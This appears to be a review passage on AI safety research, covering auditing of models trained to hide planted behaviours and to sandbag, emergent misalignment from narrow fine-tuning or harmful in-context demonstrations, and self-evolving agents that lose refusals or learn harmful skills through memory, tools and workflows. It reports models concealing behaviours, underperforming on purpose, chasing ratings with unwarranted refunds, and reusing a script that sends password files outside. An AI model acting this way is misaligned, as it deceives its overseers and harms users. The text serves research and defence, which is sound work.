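Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator can find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of such tests in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

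*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could identify models that sandbag, meaning that they do worse on a test than they can. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Any of the five could also have odd but harmless habits, included as distractions. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

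| Test | What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Chat and a second model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| AuditBench | Chat and the best tool for reading internal activity | 44% |
| AuditBench | Chat and an introspection adapter | 59% |
| Sandbagging game | Transcripts, prompting and internal probes | 1 of 5 models |
| Sandbagging game | Training the models | 2 of 5 models |

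The 44% and 59% come from Shenoy and colleagues. They put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. More access did not always help. One tool, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the investigator's success to 22.3% because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise found that a tool can help expose one planted bias but make another harder to find.

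In the sandbagging game, the auditors initially missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treats a model's quick learning of a behaviour as a sign that the behaviour was already there. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

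How a model learned a behaviour also affected whether auditors could find it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models with documents describing the behaviour and others with conversations demonstrating it. A company that trains its assistant on accepted queries is also teaching by demonstration. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations, but the two groups had also been trained differently against confessing. When that training was the same, an investigator limited to chat found 40.2% of the behaviours taught by documents and about 34% of those taught by demonstration.

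These rates may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that arises more diffusely, while Taylor and colleagues suspect that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident. Neither team planted the same behaviour once in a skill file and once in the weights, so neither compared the two routes directly.

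### Checking safety features after every update

An audit after an accident comes too late to save the customer's orders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking a model's internal features as it learns. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a request being harmful. If researchers knew the 50 features behind a model's refusals, they could check after each update that all 50 were still present and working. This would take less effort than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative calls this "differential interpretability" and says the tools for it don't exist yet.

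Researchers can compare two versions of a model with little compute. Diff Mining's usual settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 predictions from each version, so a company could run it after every update. But a single update is usually small and may draw on varied data, and training leaves the faintest traces under those conditions.

Researchers have also followed concepts as they develop during pre-training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. Attributing a feature to a particular round of training is harder, since the feature may already have been in the old model. One method trains a feature-finding tool on the old model, then adjusts it in stages to the new data and the new model. Features that appear only with both the new data and the new model probably came from the training. Each comparison takes several training runs,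 so doing one after every update would take a lot of computing power.

Nobody has shown that a short list of features covers everything that makes a model refuse. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that behaved normally when given harmful requests in plain language but complied when the requests were in a cipher. A check that used only plain requests might find every refusal feature intact in these models. It is also untested whether changes in the features give early warning that refusals will fail. Researchers would have to track the features and the refusals through many updates and see which fail first.

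The check could also mislead if an assistant learns through stored text. A comparison of weights would find nothing, even if the skill file contained a new instruction to stop refusing certain requests. The company would have to run the check with the current files in the assistant's context.

The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a system learns after release, which would require no new science. Cloos and colleagues recorded every change their agents made to their files. To log learning in the weights, a company would have to keep each version of the model and the examples that produced it. Today's auditors could interpret only part of such an archive, but without the earlier versions they would have nothing to compare the current model with.

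## When a narrow lesson changes a model's wider behaviour

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on programming answers that contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers have since produced it in many model families by training on bad medical advice, by rewarding cheating in reinforcement learning, and even by training on unpopular tastes in art and music.

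A company could do something similar by accident. Suppose hurried employees keep accepting queries that paste a customer's words straight into a database command, which is a well-known security flaw. If the company trains the assistant on accepted queries every week, it is training the assistant on insecure code.

Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training and is not just a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice does not count, because it is doing what it was trained to do. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of these, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore comes from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

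In the usual test, researchers ask a model a few open questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, the scoring model and the cut-offs. Models with the same share can also misbehave in different ways. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things.

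Emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions, so checking whether a model refuses harmful requests would not reveal it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw no strong sign of it on a standard set of harmful requests.

### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and narrow training strengthens a bad one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open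 models, and weakened features for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona hides a simpler pattern. They measured how far each test question was from the training data inside the model before fine-tuning:

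distance(*x*) = 1 − cos( *h*(*x*), *c* )

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity for question *x*, and *c* is the average activity for the training questions. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and how bad the answers were was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training.

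Those figures overstate the link for a single question, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for individual questions from the model's activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20–50% of the variation. We can therefore learn a fair amount about which questions will go wrong from the model's state before training, but much depends on the training data. Small changes in wording also matter. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, its ratings varied by an average of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, and distance did not predict whether they would rise or fall.

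The form of the training data also affects the result. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions as the advice versions, as their theory predicts, because most test questions look more like requests for advice. Bakman and colleagues explained context confusion in a similar way.

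The form also matters for repairs. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction linked to that model's own misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. So a company can't rely on one standard fix for every update that goes wrong.

The two explanations may be compatible. Training could strengthen a persona feature, and distance could determine how strongly a given question activates it.

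### When an agent also sees images

The kind of question matters even more for agents that process images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked the model about unrelated everyday pictures, sampled three answers to each question and kept the worst. The average misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100 on these questions and reached 41.2 on text-only questions.

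With a smaller LoRA add-on, the gap was even wider. The score was 39.1 on questions with pictures but only 1.2 on text. A company that tested its agent with text alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

Gulati and Raval also report that training on data with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.1. They give the same score for the small add-on trained on entirely harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

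### The same harmful answers, shown in two ways

Afonin and colleagues showed that harmful examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without fine-tuning or any other change to the model's weights. Such a prompt both exposes the model to harmful text and presents that text as a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

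The researchers took sets of eight answers from public collections of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented each answer as a demonstration, with the user's question above it, and ended with an empty space for the assistant's next answer. The other version presented the same answers word for word as excerpts from documents to consult, without the questions. They drew ten sets for each subject and tested every set on the same 64 questions, which gave 640 answers per version for each subject.

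With demonstrations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 31% of the time for money and 32% for sports. With documents, the rate was under 1% for both, a gap of 30.0 points for money and 31.6 for sports. All ten sets showed a gap in the same direction, which would happen about 0.2% of the time (2 in 2¹⁰) if the presentation made no difference.

Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical risk, so the researchers also looked at the 35 that involved neither. On those, the rates were 28.6% against 1.1% for money, and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. People who rated 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found a similar gap.

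To find out what made the difference, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight financial answers to Gemini in several ways.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
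| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

With safe documents of equal length, the instruction produced no misaligned answers, compared with 54.3% with harmful documents. The effect needs both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary obedience could be expected to give the same result, because a model that follows instructions will continue a harmful pattern when told to. But obedience would not obviously cause harmful advice about money to affect answers to questions about loneliness or philosophy.

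Models differed greatly. On Grok 4.1, the gap between financial demonstrations and documents was 10.9 points. Grok's behaviour also depended on where the text came from. When harmful answers about money appeared as its own earlier replies, with an instruction to continue, it gave misaligned answers 35% of the time. For sports, the rate was 19%. When the same harmful answers appeared as tool output, the rate was 2% or less. Gemini's rates were similar in both cases.

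GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 and most of the smaller open models showed no gap. But the researchers collected only 32 answers per condition from GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.5. With no bad answers among 32, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

These results are directly relevant to stored-text learning, because an assistant that saves whole attempts and later copies them into its context is giving itself demonstrations. A skill file looks more like a document, but it is meant to be followed, so it is closer to the last row of the table than to the second. Liu and colleagues tested a related case, in which a search program retrieved both good and harmful documents. When they prompted Gemini to follow the behaviour in the documents instead of treating them as evidence, unsafe answers on the same subject rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for money and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The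 spread to unrelated questions was weaker, and for money it was too small to be sure of.

### A few harmless facts

Harmless content can also change a model's wider behaviour. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about someone's life, such as their birthplace and taste in music. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify the person, but together they described Adolf Hitler. The researchers then asked the model its name, its parents' names and similar questions, along with five unrelated questions from the usual test for emergent misalignment.

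With about six facts in the prompt, the model answered as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The score fell less on a wider set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, partly because answers to many of those questions would reveal little of the persona.

The change was sudden. A graph of how often the model took on the persona against the number of facts is S-shaped, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula for such curves. It treats the prompt as evidence for a persona *c* over everything else, *c*′. After *N* examples, the odds are

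log( *p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′) ) = *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α)

The starting point *b* depends on what the model learned before, and is far below zero for a persona the model rarely adopts. γ is the strength of the evidence in each example, and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks.

Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0, so that each fact adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds. The probability of the persona is 0.2% with no facts, 5% after three, 50% after six and 95% after nine. The evidence builds up evenly, but most of the visible change happens between the third fact and the ninth. A tester who stopped at two facts would see a probability of 2% and might conclude that the prompt was safe. In general, the persona becomes more likely than not at

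*N** = (−*b* / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

The researchers tested the formula on a smaller Llama model with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from each persona, which in the formula adds a constant to *b*. They left some strengths of push out of the fitting, and the formula's predictions for those had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. This supports the formula better than the curve's S shape does, since many processes produce S-shaped curves.

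In one test, the behaviour became less common with more examples of the same kind, although the formula implies that they can only make it more likely. With Liu and colleagues' financial demonstrations, the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 41% with two examples to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The test used only one series of examples, so those particular examples could be responsible. But the formula also has only two outcomes, the persona or its absence, so it doesn't account for a model that refuses to continue.

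Some results from fine-tuning did not reproduce when the examples were put in a prompt instead. Berczi and colleagues tried three other datasets from the earlier fine-tuning work, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Even 90 examples in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that a prompt can only bring out a character the model already knows from pre-training, and a list of birds isn't associated with one. If so, a company can't check a training set by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the model's persona changes.

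### Playing a part

When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama remarked in some answers that the prompt seemed to describe someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that a prompted persona is largely role-play. Their early results suggested that fine-tuned personas are more deeply ingrained.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on the same Llama model in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They measured whether the model treats a statement as true by applying a linear formula to its internal activity. The formula's scores average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. They gave the model 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, through prompting, in-context examples and fine-tuning. Separately, they fine-tuned a copy on bad medical advice to make it emergently misaligned.

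Prompts and examples in context changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it treated as true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had much the same result. The model identified as the character 98% of the time, but false claims that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. When the researchers had the model make such a claim and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14% of the time.

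In the emergently misaligned copy, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model stood by false statements 56% of the time. Yet only 6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A company that looked only at those answers would have underestimated how much the model had changed.

The formula may partly track how plausible a statement sounds, but the challenges support the same conclusion. Changing the weights is not enough to make a change deep, because the depth also depends on the lesson. A more intensive kind of character training led the model to stand by its character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The researchers did not try to cause emergent misalignment with examples in the prompt, so it is unclear whether misalignment caused that way is shallow too.

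### How the two routes compare

| | Fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Usually thousands of examples, though 90 facts can be enough; closer fitting to the data brings more misalignment | Two to eight examples for Gemini and about six facts for Llama; long series of reckless advice had less effect |
| Framing | Rewriting advice as code halved the effect | Presenting demonstrations as documents nearly removed it |
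| Models | Appears in many families, at different rates | Strong in Gemini, weaker in Grok, absent in several others |
| Persistence | Lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model | Ends with the session, unless software saves the text and loads it again |
| Reversal | Often partial, and the problem can stay hidden | One fixed instruction removed it in tests on Gemini |

The routes differ most in how their effects can be reversed. Liu and colleagues added a standing instruction to treat the harmful block as untrusted evidence, and left the user's message unchanged. Prompts that had produced misaligned answers 40–56% of the time then produced none in 105 attempts each. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the instruction.

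The evidence is mixed on how easily good examples can realign a fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 were enough for a model trained on reckless financial advice, and that further bad training then had little effect. But their safe answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training worked again. Gulati and Raval used about 2,000 good examples on a different subject to retrain their vision-language model, but its misalignment score fell only from 70.7 to 40.8.

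A prompt can also counteract fine-tuning, but less so as training continues. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data and 14% after five. One interpretation is that fine-tuning moved the starting point *b* in the belief-updating formula, so the prompt had to supply more evidence to move the odds back. Nobody had yet fitted the formula to fine-tuning and prompting together.

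Counterexamples can backfire. In another version, the researchers trained the persona to appear only when a question carried a special tag. Training on ordinary assistant answers to tagged questions reduced the persona's rate from 60% to zero, but training on the same kind of answers to untagged questions raised it to 72%. Domingues and colleagues similarly warn that some repairs produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a particular cue appears.

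Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the route. Liu and colleagues matched the model and the harmful text exactly, but both of their versions were prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same model throughout, but different data for personas and for emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the routes on the same four models. Misalignment weakened with distance from the training data after fine-tuning, but not when the prompt contained eight evil answers. However, the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the answers in the prompts were to general questions, so the content could explain the difference.

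Berczi and colleagues compared the two methods more directly by teaching GPT-4.1 the same kind of facts through prompts and through fine-tuning. The model took on the persona about 90% of the time with facts in the prompt and 99% after five passes of fine-tuning, though the number of facts was not equal. They report no fine-tuning comparison for their main result, which was on Llama.

For harmful advice, the closest comparison between fine-tuning and prompting comes from two separate studies. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice, and it became broadly misaligned. Liu and colleagues put eight pieces of advice from the same public source into Qwen2.5-14B's prompt and got no misaligned answers. However, the studies used different judges and questions, and the first used 750 times as many examples. To separate the effect of the teaching method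 from the effect of the number of examples, researchers would have to teach one model the same few harmful answers both ways and then ask it the same unrelated questions.

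## How values and refusals change over many rounds of learning

A workplace assistant learns mostly from ordinary tasks, a few at a time, over months. Suppose the company's assistant saves every query that employees accept. After a year it has thousands of examples of doing what someone asked, and none of refusing to look up a colleague's salary. No single example is as bad as insecure code or reckless advice, but together they could change how the assistant behaves. To measure this drift, researchers have to test an agent before it starts learning and again as it learns.

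*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful drift, which it calls *misevolution*, in agents that improve themselves in four ways: training their own weights, storing experience, collecting tools, and rearranging the steps of their work.

### Four ways an agent can change itself

In a self-training method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers by running the code, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. Shao and colleagues tested four small models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models specialised in code, and their refusal rates for malicious software requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers ran the training again and tested every ten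 steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

The puzzles and solutions contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning caused the loss of safety, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of one model on the correct solutions instead. The share of its responses that were safe fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. How much safety the model lost therefore depended on the training method, even though both methods change the weights.

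Another agent, SEAgent, practised using computer programs on tasks of increasing difficulty. Its success rate in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, but the rate at which it completed unsafe actions on a set of risky computer tasks also rose, from 39.5% to 55.3%. After the training, it went ahead with a request to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which it had refused before.

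An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through 50 software problems three times and saved strategies to its memory. With these strategies in its context, it solved 60% of a set of such problems, up from 46%. But the share of requests for malicious software that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory held three past successes and three failures, and the actions that had earned high ratings were wrong for the new request. For example, a service agent might learn to give refunds to customers who only ask about the exchange policy. In one run, GPT-5 made this kind of mistake in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the memory, no model did.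 Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the test shows how much a bad memory can affect an agent's behavior, but not how often agents form one.

In a simulation, an agent formed a bad memory by itself. It served customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating.

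The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, then reuse it in the second, where the archive might contain a trap. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Models also rarely refused public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and the most careful model refused only 7.28% of them. These results reflect the agents' grasp of security more than drift, since an agent can write a flawed tool from the start.

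A program called AFlow tried different workflows, or arrangements of steps, and kept the one that scored best on coding problems. That workflow had the model write three answers and then choose one. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while the share of requests for malicious software that the model refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

This drop could happen without any change in the model's values. Suppose each response has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three responses are refusals, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Repeated responses to the same request are not independent in practice, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how an ordinary way to improve quality can remove most refusals.

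### Comparing the four routes

Shao and colleagues also tried a simple repair for each kind of change. The table gives one result for each.

| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of malicious software requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
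| Downloaded tools | Qwen3-235B | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code | Not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of malicious software requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repair for the weights was further training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. The other repairs were instructions to treat memories as references rather than rules, to refuse to package unsafe projects, and to avoid harmful answers when choosing among three. The memory instruction caused no measurable drop in performance, as the agent still solved 60% of its software problems.

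The table's losses of 45 points for memory and 4.5 for self-training are hard to compare because they come from different models and different tests. The memory model also had more refusals to lose, since it started out refusing 99.4% of requests, while the self-trained model refused a third. On requests for malicious software, one self-trained coding model lost nearly all of its refusals.

In one closer comparison, the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B for both memory and workflow. They concluded that the workflow did more damage because successful attacks rose by 28.7 points, compared with 21.9 for memory. However, refusals fell more with memory, by 34.4 points compared with 30.7. The two tests also started from different refusal rates, 46.3% for memory and 36.3% for the workflow, so they must have differed in more than the kind of learning. This comparison did not include self-training, so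 the study cannot show whether learning in the weights reduces refusals more than learning in text.

The zero rate without memory suggests that deleting the memory store would remove the problem, whereas the retrained model did not fully return to its starting point. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in memory, likewise reports that attacks succeeded much less often once the evolved memory was removed.

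### The same tests on newer models

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Several researchers worked on both studies, so this was not an independent replication.

In customer service, ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in 90–100% of cases with the misleading memory, compared with 0–10% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero in all four subjects. In sales, the other ten models acted unsafely in 40–80% of cases without the memory, so the memory accounts for only part of their final rate. Each subject had ten cases, so one answer changes a rate by ten percentage points.

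The repairs worked for some models and tasks but not others. A warning about the memory reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe sales answers from 100% to 0%, but its customer service answers remained 100% unsafe. Two other models gave more unsafe sales answers after the warning. With downloaded projects, a security reminder cut Claude's failure rate from 86% to 3% but barely helped three other models.

The tool tests again provide little evidence about drift. Liu, Yu and colleagues report no failures before the agents began collecting tools, but they count a failure in the reuse test only when an agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools could not have failed it.

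### Harmless experience and harmful skills

The hand-written memories rewarded bad actions, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that stored only harmless experience. Agents built on seven models collected records of ordinary web and household tasks, then received harmful tasks. All seven became less safe. On harmful browser tasks, for instance, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. So memory could still affect Claude, despite its perfect score on the misleading memories.

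A longer prompt alone could have caused this, so the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38% and Claude's 17%, almost exactly their starting rates. The rates also rose when agents retrieved more records at a time, and no model recovered as it kept learning.

Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the records involved described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. An assistant whose store holds only accepted queries runs the same risk. In some cases, though, the model had already tried and failed to complete the harmful task, and the records helped it succeed by showing it how to format its output correctly. These cases, which made up 39% of the household cases for Claude, reflect greater competence rather than weaker values.

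Storing refusals as well made the agents safer, but it also led them to refuse harmless requests. An assistant with a few stored refusals about salaries might refuse to total the payroll for the finance department.

Skill files can preserve a particular harmful procedure. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills while alternating between malicious and harmless tasks. They then erased everything except the skill library and gave the agents new harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files, which can hold passwords, to an outside address, and save it as the team's standard. Much later, another user asks for the standard scripts, and the agent sends the files again.

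The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all on the same underlying model. Every combination produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them harm carried over into the new session. Their remedy changes what the agent stores, which a warning in the prompt does not do. A second model reads each new skill and deletes or narrows its unsafe parts, but never adds text. When the system retrieves skills, it ranks them by risk as well as usefulness, and it retires those that lead to harm. In tests on one agent, this remedy cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

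Stored text can also make an agent safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file that defines their character. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, and the success rate on the weakest fell from 53% to 33%. Of the 100 most popular posts on the network, 34 discussed safety, which may explain the change. Agents on a network where other topics were popular might have become less safe.

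### Keeping drift below a limit

When a model's lessons are stored in its weights, nobody can remove an unsafe one later by deleting a line of text, so some researchers try to limit the damage during training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define the aim as learning each new task as well as possible, under the constraint that the model's safety never falls more than a set amount below where it began.

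Their measure of safety, VISAGE, comes from earlier work by Peng and colleagues. It reflects how close a model is to losing its refusals, as well as how often it refuses now. Testers nudge the weights by random amounts in many random directions and record *S*, the percentage of harmful requests that succeed after each nudge. The score is roughly

VISAGE(θ) = average of (100 − *S*) over the nudges

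Here θ stands for all the weights. Peng and colleagues found that safety collapses abruptly once the weights move beyond a certain region. A model near the edge of this region can pass an ordinary safety test and then fail after the next small update. The nudges are meant to detect when a model is that close to the edge.

If *L*ₜ is the model's error on task *t*, θₜ its weights after that task and θ₀ its weights at the start, the problem is to

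minimise Σₜ *L*ₜ(θₜ), subject to VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ) ≤ δ for every *t*

The threshold δ is the most drift that the company will accept. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 before fine-tuning and 57.0 after fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. This is a drift of 21.5, so if δ were 15, the company would have to reject the fine-tuned version.

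The comparison with θ₀ is essential when there are many rounds. If the company instead compared each week's model with the previous week's and accepted a loss of up to 2 points, the model could lose 20 points in ten weeks while passing every check.

Researchers can't enforce the constraint directly during training. Measuring VISAGE requires many safety tests on altered copies of the model, and the score isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't optimize it. Researchers therefore control something simpler, such as which examples the model trains on or the directions in which its weights may move.

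### Choosing examples and directions

A training example has a large gradient if learning it would change the weights a lot. For the learner with a single weight *w* = 2, the pair (1, 3) gives a gradient of −1, while the pair (1, 2.1), which it almost gets right, gives −0.1. Bach and colleagues suspected that examples with large gradients damage safety the most, by pulling the model back towards its state before safety training. These examples can look harmless, and many simply called for a one-word answer where the model would have written a paragraph.

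When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the 20% of Dolly examples with the largest gradients, its VISAGE score fell to 48.8. When they used the 20% with gradients closest to the median, the score fell only to 65.5. This drift of 13.0 would be within the threshold of 15.

They then trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low error and keeps the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

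| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| The fifth with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Judging by the models trained on a random fifth of the data, training on less data explains some of the improvement, but not most of it. Models trained on selected examples did about as well on their tasks as models trained on everything, or better. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Selection did not stop drift, as harmful requests still succeeded more often than on the original models, where the rates were 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama. The method also needs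 51% more computation.

The other approach is to let the model train on everything but remove the part of each update that would affect safety. Let *g* be the gradient for the new task, and let the columns of *U* be perpendicular directions of length one in which a change would affect refusals. The adjusted gradient is

*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

Suppose a model has two weights and its refusals depend only on the first. If the gradient *g* is (3, 4), the adjusted gradient is (0, 4). The model still learns from the second part, and a small step leaves refusals unchanged. A larger step could affect them. The directions that affect refusals also shift as the weights change, so the system has to recompute those directions regularly. It can protect only the refusals that its reference examples cover.

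The best-developed test of this idea, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used projection to protect models' general abilities while they were taught safety. Compared with the same training without it, projection raised the average gain across the paper's tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The mathematics is the same in the other direction, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether projection protects refusals while a model learns office work.

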